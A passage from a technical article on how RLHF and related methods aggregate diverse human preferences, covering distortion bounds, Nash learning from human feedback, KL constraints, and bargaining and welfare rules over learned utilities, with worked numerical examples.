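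Gölz and colleagues get much better guarantees by assuming that people make mistakes. In their model, everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities and a shared choice sensitivity β. If β is 5, the 51% who barely care would choose almost at random, and B would win 74% of comparisons. The model covers a single prompt, lets training set the probability of each response separately, and allows unlimited people, each of whom may compare only one pair.

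### Two straight lines around a curve

The central argument converts win rates into limits on average utility. With β at 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. For a smaller gap d, the probability of picking the better response exceeds one half by σ(5d) − ½. The logistic curve flattens as d grows, so between 0 and 1 it lies below its tangent at zero and above the straight line that joins its two ends:

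0.493 · d ≤ σ(5d) − ½ ≤ 1.25 · d

For other values of β, the two slopes are σ(β) − ½ and β/4. Because no utility is below 0, it follows that for every person

P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ 1.25 · u(x) − 0.493 · u(y)

If the person prefers x, the left side is at most 1.25 · u(x) − 1.25 · u(y), which is at most 1.25 · u(x) − 0.493 · u(y). If the person prefers y, the left side is at most 0.493 · u(x) − 0.493 · u(y), which is also at most 1.25 · u(x) − 0.493 · u(y).

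The right side is linear in the utilities, so the inequality also holds for averages over the whole population. Write U(x) for the average utility of x. If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, then 0 ≤ 1.25 · U(x) − 0.493 · U(y), and therefore U(y) is at most 2.53 times U(x). This factor is the ratio of the two slopes:

D(β) = (β/4) / (σ(β) − ½) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

A majority vote between two responses thus never picks one with less than 1/D of the other's average utility. The 70/30 example fits this limit. Its utilities are on the 0 to 1 scale, with β equal to 5, if we divide them by 5 and give each person's less preferred response a utility of 0. A is then worth 0.2 to 70% of people, for an average of 0.14, and B is worth 1 to the other 30%, for an average of 0.30. A narrowly wins the vote, although B's average utility is 2.1 times as high.

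### Why no method can guarantee more

No method that sees one comparison per person can have a distortion below D. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population with a small minority that cares intensely and a large majority that cares a little. With β at 5, it could look like this:

| | 19.9% of people | 80.1% of people | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Every other response | 0 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

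The minority picks A over any other response 99.3% of the time, and the majority does so 37.8% of the time. Overall, A wins

0.199 × 0.993 + 0.801 × 0.378 = 0.500

of its comparisons. Everyone is indifferent among the other responses, so those pairs split evenly too. The whole dataset looks like a record of coin tosses, whichever response happens to be A.

If there are a thousand responses, any method must give at least one of them a probability of at most one in a thousand, however it uses the coin tosses. In the population where that response is A, the method achieves an average utility of about 0.08 when 0.20 was available, a ratio of nearly 2.5. As the majority's preference gets weaker and the number of responses grows, the ratio approaches 2.53.

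As in the 70/30 example, the choice curve gives mild preferences more weight per unit of utility than strong ones. The majority here has about two and a half times as much influence per unit of utility at stake as the minority. If choice probabilities rose linearly with the utility gap, win rates would reveal average utilities and the loss would disappear.

The curve is close to a straight line when β is small, so D is only 1.08 when β is 1. As β grows, D approaches β/2, so more reliable judges give a worse guarantee, because their choices depend more on which response they prefer and less on how strongly they prefer it. In Gölz and colleagues' error bounds, however, halving β, which makes judges noisier, roughly quadruples the number of people a method needs for the same sampling error.

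A method that uses several answers from each person can avoid the limit, because correlations between those answers may reveal that the minority exists. But even with several answers per person, the limit still applies to any method that assigns a probability of at most 1/m to a response that loses every majority vote. Standard training without a KL constraint meets this condition, as do many voting rules.

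### Standard training without a KL limit

Without a limit on KL divergence, RLHF and direct preference optimisation both end up giving all the probability to the response with the highest Borda score. This can lose utility twice over, once between the winner and the comparison pool and again between the pool and the best response. The following population, again with β at 5, is an instance of the construction that Gölz and colleagues use to prove it:

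| | 11.2% of people | 8.6% of people | 80.2% of people | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.154 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.112 |
| C | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.044 |

A and C each win half of their comparisons with B. If nearly every comparison in the data involves B, a tiny increase in C's utility gives C the highest Borda score, and training selects C. A's average utility is 3.5 times C's, and A would beat C in a direct vote with 54% of the votes.

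Gölz and colleagues used the straight-line bounds twice to get an upper limit of D², which is 6.42 when β is 5. Alipour and Goyal have since reduced this limit to 2D, or 5.07 for the same β. Their argument has two steps. Let W be the response with the highest Borda score and X the one with the highest average utility.

First, W wins at least half of its comparisons with the pool, so the pool's average utility is at most D · U(W).

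The second step uses a hypothetical response worth 0 to everyone. W's win rate against the pool is higher than this response's by at most 1.25 · U(W), and X's is higher by at least 0.493 times U(X) minus the pool's average utility. Since W's win rate is at least as high as X's, U(X) minus the pool's average utility is also at most D · U(W). Adding the bounds from the two steps gives U(X) ≤ 2D · U(W).

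The new limit, 2D, is smaller than the older D² only when D is above 2, which happens when β is above about 3.8. Alipour and Goyal prove the same 2D limit for the Copeland rule. Both limits hold for any number of responses, unlike the classical results.

### Playing win rates as a game

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed for language models, treats training as a game between two players who each choose a policy. Each policy responds to the same prompt, a random person picks the better response, and a player's payoff is their probability of winning minus their probability of losing. The goal of training is an equilibrium policy, which no other policy can beat more than half the time.

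Such a policy always exists, even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose those majorities are 55%, 60% and 65%. The equilibrium policy then produces A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time, and every response wins half of its comparisons against this mixture. If one response beats every other in a majority vote, the equilibrium policy always produces that response. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) traces it to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984.

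The proof that Nash learning has a distortion of D is short. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. By the straight-line bound, the best policy's average utility is therefore at most D times that of the equilibrium policy. This matches the lower limit on distortion for all methods.

A KL limit doesn't affect the argument, as long as it applies to both players. The proof only requires the permitted policies to form a closed, convex set, so it also works for a limit on the chi-squared divergence. If developers use a KL penalty instead, the guarantee compares the trained policy with all policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is no larger than its own.

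The table shows the guarantees without a KL limit. For standard training, the lower end of each range comes from Gölz and colleagues' formula, and the upper end is the smaller of D² and 2D.

| β | How often people pick a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Distortion of standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 5.07 |
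| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 10.0 |

Randomising seems to be important for reaching D. Alipour and Goyal prove that a deterministic rule using only win rates rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 5β/8 when β is large, compared with β/2 for Nash learning. But randomising alone is not enough, because a rule that picks a random person and gives everyone that person's first choice has a distortion that grows in proportion to the number of responses.

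### When the policy must stay near the reference

A KL limit can make standard training much worse. Without one, training only has to find a good response. With one, the best response may be out of reach, and training has to choose well among those that remain. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. A version of their example with β at 5 has three responses:

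| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |
| Win rate against C | 3.2% | 3.6% | – |

Suppose C makes up 99% of the comparison pool, and A and B make up half a percent each. B does slightly better against C than A does, so B has the higher Borda score. The fitted utilities are 0 for C, −3.31 for B and −3.36 for A.

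Now suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often and almost never produces C. A KL limit of 0.69 is just enough to move all the probability to either A or B, but no permitted policy can produce C often enough to matter. B's fitted utility is only slightly higher than A's, but training uses the full KL limit to move all the probability to B. The trained policy therefore has an average utility of about 0.03, while always producing A would give 0.194, 6.5 times as much.

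The error comes from the flat end of the logistic curve. Although the 97% prefer A to B, they prefer C so strongly to both that they choose A over C only 1.1 percentage points more often than B over C. The 3% choose at random between A and C but nearly always choose B over C, a 49-point difference that puts B ahead overall. With β at 10, a similar population can produce a ratio of more than 600.

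Comparing A and B directly would have prevented the mistake, because A beats B 71% of the time. The permitted policies can produce responses other than A and B only rarely, so Nash learning uses this win rate and chooses A. The reward model was fitted mostly to comparisons with C, and no set of utilities, one per response, can match all three win rates.

Standard training can do even worse if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently from one pool. Gölz and colleagues prove that, for some ways of pairing responses, its distortion is unbounded for any β. They raise the same concern about chatbot leaderboards, which also fit a Bradley-Terry model to many people's votes and may show new or highly ranked models more often.

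### How much the comparison pool matters

The example would not work if the comparison pool resembled the reference policy. The pool would then consist almost entirely of A and B, A would win 71% of the comparisons between them, and standard training would choose A.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds more generally. The paper studies RLHF with clipped rewards, which limits how extreme the learned utilities can be. Let M be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison pool and its probability under the reference policy. For a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion is of order β · M, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the pool and the reference policy are the same, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant.

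The bound grows with the logarithm of the mismatch, so moderate mismatches are tolerable. A response that is ten times as common in the pool as under the reference policy has a log ratio of 2.3, and one that is a million times as common has a log ratio of 13.8, which makes the bound only six times as large. The three-response example depends on a far larger mismatch. For training to give B 95% of the probability, the reference policy would have to produce C about once in 10⁹⁰ responses, a log ratio of about 207. If C were more common than that, training would use more of its KL allowance on C, which has a much higher learned utility. A particular long text can easily have a probability that low, but a whole kind of answer rarely does.

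This suggests that the exponential result has more to do with how comparisons are collected than with RLHF itself. A developer can avoid the problem by collecting comparisons of the reference policy's own responses. Reusing comparisons of other models' responses, as NVIDIA did for *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, brings it back to some degree. But the theorem is about clipped rewards, and "of order β" leaves out a constant factor, so the theorem doesn't show that standard training matches Nash learning's guarantee.

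### What a 0 to 1 scale assumes

All these results depend on putting everyone's utilities on a common scale, which a shared β does by assuming that people who answer more consistently care more. In the example with the coin tosses, the 80.1% picked another response over A 62% of the time, which under a shared β means that they barely cared. But they might care as much as the minority and answer carelessly, with a gap of 1 and a β of 0.5. The comparisons would be the same, but the other responses would have an average utility of 0.80 and A would have 0.20, so the large loss would come from choosing A.

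The upper limit of 1 matters too, because it makes β the largest possible difference in utility between two responses, measured in units of the noise in people's choices. Gölz and colleagues suggest that if people pick the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and Nash learning's distortion is at most 2.34, which they consider reasonable. But the 1% may come from slips of attention, which are no rarer when the stakes are higher. If a dangerous medical error is 100 noise units worse than a correct answer, β is 100 and the distortion is only guaranteed to be at most 50.

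The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale, which comparisons don't determine. If everyone in the coin-toss example got an extra 0.5 from receiving any response, the averages would be 0.70 and 0.58. The ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.2, while the amount of utility lost would stay at 0.12. The proofs also require that no utility be negative, so zero has to be at least as bad as the worst response anyone could receive. For a chatbot that can do serious harm, this puts ordinary answers close together near the top of the scale, where the ratio can be close to 1 even when users would care about the difference.

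### Worst cases and typical cases

A lower distortion doesn't mean that a method does better for a given population. Suppose that β is 5 and that the two groups in the example about lending money to a brother have these utilities, which fit their rankings:

| | 65% of people | 35% of people | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: blunt refusal | 1 | 0 | 0.65 |
| B: gentle refusal | 0.7 | 1 | 0.81 |
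| C: considerations | 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

The blunt refusal, A, beats B 53% of the time and C 67% of the time, so Nash learning always chooses it. With an equal mix of the three responses in the comparison pool, standard training without a KL limit chooses the gentle one, which is the best of the three on average. Nash learning has the stronger guarantee because it never does very badly, but it can still do somewhat worse than standard training, as it does here.

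Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured losses using 3,369 people's real ratings of four coffees as utilities. They simulated one comparison per person and calculated the average utility of the resulting policies for people whose comparisons were not used in training. They did this for the whole population and for five overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. For each group, they compared the policy with the best single policy for that group.

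With β at 4, Nash learning's ratio for its worst group averaged 1.27, while D is 2.07. For Nash learning, though, D limits only the whole population's loss. The coffee ratios may be low partly because every policy, including the benchmark, had to stay within a KL divergence of 0.5 of an even mix of the four coffees. This limits how much better the best policy can be.

The study's main concern is that a policy can benefit the population as a whole while harming a group within it. When the simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, Nash learning's worst-group ratio was 1.28, worse than the 1.12 from serving the four coffees at random. Training had raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. Wojtowicz and colleagues make a similar point about distortion, which measures the total loss but not who bears it.

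Brodkey and colleagues address this by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. A chatbot could infer these groups from account settings or saved instructions. A user in several groups can receive only one policy, so solving a separate game for each group wouldn't work. Their algorithm keeps a candidate policy for every group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the candidates for that user's groups. After each comparison, it updates those candidates.

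In the long run, this keeps distortion to at most D for every group at once. The guarantee improves if a group's members agree, and approaches 1 if they share a favourite response that the KL limit allows. In the coffee test, the worst-group ratio was 1.08. In a second test, a language model played different personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The worst-group ratio was 1.07, compared with 1.36 under Nash learning. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at some of the data, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other groups.

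### Sharing the policy in proportion

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that if 51% of people prefer one of two responses and 49% prefer the other, both RLHF and NLHF always produce the first, unless a KL penalty prevents this. A shift of two percentage points in opinion would reverse the policy completely. They propose that a response's probability should instead be at least roughly proportional to the share of people who like it best.

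The exact version of this idea is the rule that copies a random person's first choice. But win rates don't always determine how many people rank each response first. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's favourite. If half instead rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but B is now the favourite of half the population. The rule would choose B with probability zero in the first population and one half in the second, and no method that uses only the win rates can do both.

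The win rates do limit how many people can like each response best. Everyone who likes a response best prefers it to each alternative, so their share can't exceed its lowest win rate. If people choose without errors in the example about the loan, the lowest win rates are 65% for A, 35% for B and 0% for C. These add up to 100%, so they must be the shares of first choices. Kim and colleagues work out which shares are consistent with the comparisons and build a policy close to them. They prove that the policy gives each response at least some fraction of its proportional share and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. An adjustable setting moves the policy towards the majority winner.

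A proportional policy can lose a lot of average utility. Suppose there are a hundred responses, each with utility 1 for a different 1% of people and 0 for everyone else, and one more response with utility 0.9 for everybody. An exactly proportional policy never produces the response that everybody likes, so average utility is 0.01 instead of 0.9. Cases like this are why copying a random person's choice has poor distortion.

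A proportional policy also doesn't tailor responses to individual users. In the loan example, it would give everyone the blunt refusal 65% of the time, including those who dislike it. Only about 55% of users would get their favourite response (0.65² + 0.35²), compared with 65% if the policy always refused bluntly.

Variety helps more when the user can choose among several responses. Cai and Zheng prove that some policy, sampled k times, has at least a k/(k + 1) chance of producing a response that the user likes at least as much as a single response from any rival policy. That is 67% for two responses and 80% for four, and no method can guarantee more in general. Sampling repeatedly from a Nash policy may add nothing, because such a policy can give the same response every time, as with the blunt refusal.

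## Bargaining and welfare rules applied to learned utilities

A developer who records who made each choice can fit a separate utility for each person or group, then combine the utilities by an explicit rule. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) calls each such person or group a party. In its opening example, half of the population values responses A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair, so they can't single out B. Separate utilities show that B gives both parties 0.5, while A and C each give one party 0.

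Even here, the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter. A policy that tosses a coin between A and C also gives both parties 0.5 on average. The coin toss would be better for both parties if B were worth 0.4 to each, and worse if B were worth 0.6, although each party ranks the three responses the same way in every case. Each party's learned utility also has its own arbitrary zero and scale, and the rules for combining utilities differ in which of these affect the result.

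### What each rule needs

Write V_m for party m's average learned utility under a policy. The disagreement point gives each party a utility d_m, which is what it gets if the parties reach no agreement. Five rules cover most proposals:

- The sum maximises the total of the V_m.
- The plain product maximises the V_m multiplied together.
- The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the gains, V_m − d_m, among policies that leave nobody below d_m.
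- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as high as it can.
- Maximin maximises the smallest V_m.

Suppose party 1's utility changes from V to aV + b, with a greater than zero. Under the sum, b adds the same amount to every policy's total, so it doesn't affect the choice of policy, but a multiplies party 1's weight. Under Nash bargaining, the disagreement utility d changes in the same way as V, so b cancels from the gain and a multiplies every policy's product by the same factor, leaving the choice unchanged. Under the plain product, a still has no effect on the choice, but b can change it. Maximin compares one party's utility directly with another's, so the utilities must share a zero and a scale.

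For example, suppose a chatbot writes a fixed-length summary of a dispute and gives a share t of it to party 1's case. The parties' true utilities are t and 1 − t, and having no summary is worth 0 to both. The table shows the share each rule gives party 1 when only party 1's learned utility changes.

| Party 1's learned utility | Sum | Plain product | Nash bargaining | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Maximin |
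|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | any share | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10t | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| t + 1 | any share | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| t² | 0 or 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| √t | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Multiplying party 1's utility by 10 gives party 1 the whole summary under the sum but only an eleventh of it under maximin, which treats party 1 as already well off. The two bargaining solutions don't change in the third row because party 1's disagreement utility also rises by 1.

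The last two rows are nonaffine changes, and they shift the result of every rule. For t², the Nash product is t²(1 − t), which peaks at t = 2/3, so party 1 gets two thirds if the chatbot has to settle on one split. If it can randomise, writing one-sided summaries, half of them for each party, raises the product of the learned utilities from 0.15 to 0.25. For √t, randomising doesn't help, and party 1 gets a third.

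*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses the square-root case as an example of risk aversion. The party with the square-root utility gains more per unit when it has little, so the Nash solution gives it a smaller share. If the curve describes the party's actual attitude to gambles, the smaller share is the intended result of Nash's theory. But a wrong link function that compresses large gaps can produce the same curve, and the party then loses part of its share because of a modelling error.

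The choice of zero affects the outcome under the plain product, even if everyone's utility shifts by the same amount. With utilities t and 2(1 − t), the product still gives party 1 half. Adding a constant C to both utilities, without moving the disagreement point, changes party 1's share to (2 − C)/4. That is 1/4 when C is 1, and the share falls to nothing when C is 2 or more, as it would under the sum. In general, log(V + C) is close to log C + V/C when C is large, so maximizing the product becomes close to maximizing the sum, and the scales of the utilities matter again.

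### Arguments for the product and for the sum

John Nash derived the bargaining solution in 1950 from four conditions. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) lists them as Pareto efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Efficiency rules out an agreement if another would benefit someone and harm nobody. Symmetry requires equal gains when the parties' positions are interchangeable. Scale invariance means that rescaling a party's utility or adding a constant to it does not change the agreement. Independence means that removing options the parties did not choose does not change their choice.

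The proof for two parties starts by rescaling the utilities so that disagreement gives each party 0 and the agreement with the largest product gives each party 1. No available pair of utilities can then add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such an agreement into the one at (1, 1) would raise the product above 1. If every pair of non-negative utilities adding up to at most 2 were available, symmetry and efficiency would require (1, 1). Removing the options that aren't actually available can't change that choice, and neither can undoing the rescaling. The mixing step requires policies that can randomise and utilities that correctly value gambles, so the proof needs the cardinal information that a nonaffine error destroys.

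Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced independence with a monotonicity condition in 1975. If the options improve so that party 1 could get more at every level of party 2's utility, party 1 must not end up with less. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes their solution as giving up scale invariance, but the solution compares gains as fractions of each party's largest gain, and these fractions don't change when a party's utility is rescaled. With learned utilities, the largest gain is hard to estimate because it depends on the party's favourite response, and a response that wins all its comparisons has no finite best-fitting utility.

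The main argument for summing utilities is John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. It assumes that every person's preferences and society's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Multiplying one person's utility by 10 and dividing their weight by 10 gives the same social preferences, so someone has to decide how to compare one person's unit with another's.

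Nash bargaining breaks one of Harsanyi's conditions. In the opening example, with disagreement utilities of 0, A and C both have a Nash product of 0, while a coin toss between them has a product of 0.25. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition requires a society that is indifferent between A and C to be indifferent between either of them and the coin toss. Some people take this as an objection to the product, while others take it as an objection to Harsanyi, because the coin toss gives both parties a chance.

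Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, summarise a result that favours the product of people's gains over a benchmark when each person's utility is cardinal but comparisons between people have no meaning. The result requires the social ranking to respect unanimous preferences, and the ranking of two options to depend only on people's utilities for those two. (Economists call the second condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it differs from Nash's condition of the same name.) The product is the only welfare function that meets these requirements, and no welfare function meets them without a benchmark.

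That invariance is a serious drawback when one party has much more at stake than the other. Suppose the model must choose between two responses. One would poison party 1, and party 2 finds the other slightly dull. If each party's disagreement utility is that of its worse response, and the model chooses party 1's preferred response with probability p, the product of gains is p(1 − p) times a constant. This is largest when p is one half, however much party 1 has at stake. Elokda and colleagues acknowledge that the rule allocates things at random in many one-off problems.

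Parties can do better by bargaining over the whole policy than over each topic separately. Suppose two parties disagree about medical and legal questions, which are equally common. Party 1 values getting its way at 4 on medicine and 1 on law, while party 2 values it at 1 on medicine and 4 on law. Bargaining over each topic separately would give each party its way half the time on both topics, worth 2.5 in total. Bargaining over both topics at once gives party 1 its way on medicine and party 2 its way on law, which is worth 4 to each.

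But such trades rely on comparing one party's gaps across prompts, and choice sensitivity may differ from prompt to prompt. Scale invariance doesn't correct for this, because it only covers a single scale factor per party. If each party finds the topic that matters most to it harder to judge, with a sensitivity of 0.25 there and 4 on the other topic, its true gaps of 4 and 1 are learned as 1 and 4. Nash bargaining then gives each party its way on the topic it cares less about, which is worth only 1 to each, less than they would get from coin tosses.

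### Weight for consistency

The standard fit measures each judge's utility in units of that judge's noise, so adding learned utilities gives more weight to more consistent judges. Suppose a tutoring chatbot can answer each question with hints or with a full solution. Teachers prefer hints by 1 unit of utility, and students prefer full solutions by 2. Teachers choose carefully, with a sensitivity of 4, so they pick hints 98% of the time and their learned utility gap is 4. Students have a sensitivity of 1, so they pick full solutions 88% of the time and their learned gap is 2.

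The table shows the share of questions that would get hints, with each party's utility set to 0 for the kind of answer it likes less.

| Rule | True utilities | Learned utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0% | 100% |
| Nash bargaining | 50% | 50% |
| Maximin | 67% | 33% |

If the teachers judge carefully, maximizing the sum of learned utilities gives them everything, while maximin halves their share. Nash bargaining gives the same split whether or not they judge carefully, but it also does not account for the students having twice as much at stake.

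Disagreement within a party and the amount of data it provides can also change its learned scale. If a party is a group whose members disagree, its win rates move towards 50% and its learned utility gaps shrink, even if every member has strong preferences. The amount of data matters when the fit penalizes large utilities. Suppose two parties each prefer one response to another 80% of the time. With a ridge penalty whose constant is 1, the learned gap is 1.31 for a party with 100 comparisons and 0.68 for a party with five, so the party with less data would have about half the weight in a sum of utilities.

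One remedy is to normalise each party's utilities before adding them. Range normalisation gives a party's worst response 0 and its best 1. This removes the effect of sensitivity, because multiplying every gap by β also multiplies the range by β. But it assumes that every party has the same amount at stake between its best and worst responses.

Range normalisation also lets a response that nobody wants affect the choice between the others. When only hints and full solutions are available, both groups' normalised gaps are 1, so the two options have the same sum. An insulting answer might have a learned utility 12 below a full solution for teachers and 2 below hints for students. Including it widens the teachers' range from 4 to 16 and the students' from 2 to 4, so their normalised gaps between hints and solutions shrink to 0.25 and 0.5. The sum now favours full solutions, although neither group's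 learned utilities for hints and solutions have changed.

Variance normalisation divides each party's utilities by their standard deviation over a pool of responses. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have defended it as a way to give everyone an equal say. It assumes that utilities vary equally across the pool for every party. Suppose party 1 values one response in a hundred at 1 and the rest at 0, while party 2 values half at 1 and half at 0. The standard deviations are about 0.1 and 0.5, so party 1's favourite counts about five times as much as any of party 2's. Adding more copies of party 1's favourite to the pool would reduce its weight.

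Normalising within each prompt also assumes that each party has as much at stake on one prompt as on any other. That would prevent the trade between medicine and law. Normalising once over all prompts allows the trade but keeps any errors caused by differences in sensitivity between topics. A developer can't determine from the comparisons which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

### Valuing the disagreement point

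Nash bargaining avoids these assumptions about scale only if the developer can measure each party's utility at the disagreement point. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) discusses a precedent in models trained on several tasks. The tasks are treated as the parties bargaining over a change to the shared weights, and disagreement leaves the weights unchanged. In RLHF, the equivalent of disagreement is skipping preference training and keeping the reference policy.

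Comparisons can value this fallback. Party m's gain is its average utility under the new policy minus its average under the reference policy:

gain_m = E[r_m(x, y) under π] − E[r_m(x, y) under π_ref]

Subtracting a party's disagreement utility cancels the unknown zero of its utility, and the Nash solution does not depend on the unknown scale. These invariances imply that unlimited comparisons of the relevant responses determine the Nash solution exactly, if each party follows the Bradley-Terry model with a sensitivity that stays constant across its comparisons.

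A developer could normalise each party's reward model on samples from the reference policy, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their single reward model. Subtracting the mean would set each party's disagreement utility to 0, and dividing by the standard deviation would do no harm.

Other fallbacks are harder to value than a refusal, which is a response that people can compare with others. If disagreement means that nobody gets a chatbot, or that users move to a competitor, comparisons among the developer's own responses don't show how much people value that outcome.

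Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, mention another option, subtracting each party's minimum reward. This also removes the unknown zero, but the minimum is among the least certain estimates in the fit. A response that loses every comparison has a best-fitting utility of minus infinity. As the estimated minimum falls, every gain grows by a large constant, and maximizing the product of the gains becomes close to maximizing a sum.

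Small errors in the disagreement utility can greatly change a party's weight. Maximising the product of the gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, so at the optimum a party's weight is 1/gain. If a party's true gain is 0.2 but the developer overestimates its disagreement utility by 0.1, its measured gain is 0.1 and its weight doubles. Parties that gain least from training are therefore the most sensitive to this error.

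The choice of fallback also affects who benefits. In the summary example, suppose the reference policy gives utilities of 0.4 to party 1 and 0.1 to party 2, leaving the rest of the summary blank. The Nash solution splits the remaining half equally, giving party 1 a share of 0.65, so a group that the original model served well keeps its advantage. If no policy improves on the reference for one party without harming another, bargaining can't correct an unfair reference policy.

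The fallback matters in bargaining theory because each party could refuse to agree. Results on alternating offers also show that patient, rational bargainers come close to the Nash solution. But labelers make no offers and can't veto a model. The reference policy is a convenient fallback because it is measurable, but a developer who uses it still needs a reason to treat it as fair.

### Training on several learned utilities

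Zhong and colleagues provide the most detailed theory of multi-party training. Their model gives party m the utility

R_m(x, y) = θ_m · φ(x, y) + C₀

where φ is a known list of features and θ_m contains the party's weights on them. All the weights are combinations of r shared directions, so one party's comparisons help to estimate another's utility. The method fits the weights jointly and works out a range of plausible weights for each party. It then chooses the policy with the highest product of party utilities under the least favourable plausible weights. This discourages the policy from relying on features that the data cover poorly.

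With d features, M parties and n comparisons per party, the shortfall from the best product is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most proportional to

√[(r² + d · r² · log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n]

Another factor measures how well the data cover the features of the best policy's responses. Having many features loosens the bound less when there are more parties. The same bound holds if the method instead maximises the average or the smallest utility, so a developer can choose among the three rules without needing much more data for one than another.

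The constant C₀ must exceed the largest possible magnitude of θ_m · φ so that every utility is positive, as the product requires. It cancels from every comparison, so the data contain no information about it. Zhong and colleagues remark that different values of C₀ may lead to different policies and that their guarantees depend on the value chosen.

The tutoring example shows how large this effect can be. If the features put zero halfway between hints and solutions, the learned utilities range from −2 to 2 for teachers and from −1 to 1 for students, so C₀ must be above 2. The best policy gives hints on a share (C₀ + 4)/8 of questions, up to 100%. That share is about 75% when C₀ is just above 2, 88% when it is 3, and 100% when it is 4 or more, which matches the policy that maximizes the sum of utilities. All of these values of C₀ fit the comparisons equally well.

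Zhong and colleagues favour the product partly because it ignores individual scales, so no party dominates by having larger utilities. But this holds only when a factor multiplies the whole of R_m, including C₀, and choice sensitivity multiplies only θ_m. A more consistent judge can therefore still gain weight under their product. For example, if the teachers were as careless as the students, their learned gap would be 1 instead of 4, and with C₀ just above 2 the share of hints would fall from about 75% to zero. The bargaining version in their appendix subtracts a separate zero point for each party, which solves both problems if someone can supply those zero points.

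The simulation had 24 parties in three clusters, three prompts and nine possible responses. With 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party, the joint method came closer to the best product than separate fitting or pooling did. Pooling fell well short however much data it had. Because the simulated true utilities included the constant, the test could not show the effect of choosing it wrongly.

Maximin training has had more tests on language models. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, describe the best-known version, MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024. It fits a reward model to each group and solves

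maximise over π: min over groups u of {E[r_u(x, y)] − λ · E[KL(π ‖ π_ref)]}

The penalty is the same for every group, so the group with the lowest average learned reward counts as the worst off. But the zero point of each group's reward is arbitrary, and unless the developer sets it, for example by subtracting the mean reward under the reference policy, a group can appear badly off because of how its reward model was initialised.

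Mukherjee and colleagues present a lemma that seems to avoid the problem but can't be true in general. It identifies the worst-off group as the one whose reward, used alone in training, would produce the policy with the highest entropy. But adding a large constant to this group's reward leaves its policy unchanged and can make another group the worst off. Using entropy to pick the worst-off group would also tend to favour groups with small learned scales, whose labelers may just be careless or divided.

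Their experiments address a different weakness, the shortage of data from small groups. They simulated a majority that wanted concise film reviews and a minority that wanted them to be positive as well. A GPT-2 model trained with MaxMin-RLHF had an average minority score of 0.590 when the minority supplied 1% of the data and 0.673 when it supplied 20%. Sharing features between the groups' reward models raised these scores to 0.687 and 0.725. On school mathematics problems, sharing helped when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less but hurt when it supplied 15% or 20%.

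Training on the true scores reached 0.808 on the film reviews. Some of the remaining shortfall may come from zeros and scales rather than a lack of data. The simulated labelers always picked the response with the higher score, so their choices gave no direct information about how far apart the two scores were. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Park and colleagues use a family of rules that includes both the average and the minimum:

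Agg_α(r) = (1/α) · log[(1/N) · Σ_i exp(α · r_i)]

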